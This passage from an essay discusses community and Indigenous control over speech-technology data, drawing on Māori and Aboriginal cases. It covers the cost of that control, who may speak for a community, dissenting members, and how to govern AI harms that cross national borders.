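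Their phrase "stakeholders or governments" also leaves open which of the two to choose, and the choice matters because a government may itself be the threat. Cooper and colleagues write that until the mid-20th century the Australian government forbade Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people to speak their own languages in government and mission schools. In Myanmar, the state's own army attacked the Rohingya.

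### Cost and the question of who speaks

Community control takes people and money. Berman and colleagues discuss a speech technology project covering more than 1,000 languages. If each language needed two or three specialists, as at Te Hiku, the project would need 2,000 to 3,000 specialists. A large developer could probably pay them, but it might not find them for languages with only a few elderly speakers. Kennedy and Vargas Campos admit that their method takes time and money, and that communities with bad memories of earlier research may refuse to take part.

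Communities could reduce the cost of engineering by sharing the technical work, but each would still have to judge its own language and customs. Cooper and colleagues' interviewees suggested building a "digital shell" for one community that others can adapt. Papa Reo, a language platform led by Te Hiku, is similar. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes it as a seven-year project, with funding from the New Zealand government, that will let smaller communities build their own tools and keep their data.

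It is also unclear who may speak for a community. Te Hiku answers to five tribes, Keegan is negotiating with three, and Te Mana Raraunga campaigns for Māori in general. Cooper and colleagues recommend working through representative bodies because they have more power against a university or company than an individual does. But such a body may represent its most active members better than the rest. In a school, the head teacher, the teaching union, parents and pupils could each claim to speak for those affected, and pupils usually have the least say.

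How researchers consult people also matters. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes "yarning", a form of group storytelling that fits an Indigenous custom of putting the group before the individual. Surveying people individually might produce different answers. Yarning may be better for decisions about shared recordings, but someone who disagrees with the elders may find it easier to say so in private.

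### Dissenters

In its principles, Te Mana Raraunga calls for a balance between individual and group rights, but adds that collective Māori rights will prevail in some contexts. That could harm a singer who wants everyone to hear a recording that the tribe wants to restrict. Māori also disagree about the rules. The Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru argues that discussions of Māori data sovereignty have typically ignored traditional Māori forms of ownership, and proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's.

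Some of these conflicts disappear if different people decide different questions. Soutar can use ChatGPT without anyone else's permission, while a tribe decides whether to license its archive. For recordings, a community could require both its own consent and the speaker's. That would protect speakers who want privacy, but the singer who wants an audience would need a right to appeal if the community refused.

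A community that is unsure may prefer to restrict its data, because it can open an archive later but can't recall copies of a released model. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Cooper and colleagues report that over 90% of the Australian languages still in use or under revival are endangered, and the last fluent speakers of one could die while a committee deliberates.

### Worldwide releases and harms that cross borders

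When OpenAI published Whisper's code and model, people everywhere could download them the same day. No Māori body could have monitored every use or withdrawn the copies. Oversight that begins at deployment comes too late for a model like that, so communities would have to act while developers are still collecting data.

*Whose Knowledge?* (AIthropology Lab, 2026) reports that a September 2026 meeting held by UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research organisation, proposed shared "data commons" in which communities set the conditions for using their data. Wikimedia Australia has published a guide to Indigenous data sovereignty, according to Janke's *Wikimedia and GLAMs* (2026), so even a worldwide platform can have local guidance. These arrangements help when developers ask permission first, but a licence does little to stop a developer who copies audio from the web unless a court or regulator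 will enforce it.

Communities have some bargaining power. Te Hiku trained on more than three times as many hours of audio as Whisper's data included for Māori, although some of Te Hiku's audio was in English. A company that wants the best Māori model may therefore need the station's archive, which it can get only by accepting the station's terms. Communities have less to bargain with if their recordings are already online.

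The proposal is weakest for harms that spread far beyond the people who use a system. One country's citizens may vote to allow a model that helps with biology, but a pathogen made with its help could kill people in countries that had no vote. Giving every affected community a veto would block almost everything, and in a worldwide vote, the majority could ignore the few people most at risk.

Berman and colleagues could reply that governments can negotiate common limits, and that their paper is mainly about effects on society such as community erasure. Both replies are fair. But negotiators would have to agree on which model capabilities to prohibit before anyone had seen them cause harm, so they would depend heavily on predictions. A shared limit on help with making pathogens is at least easier to justify across borders than a shared rule about tribal recordings, because people in Auckland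 and Accra have much the same reasons to fear an epidemic.
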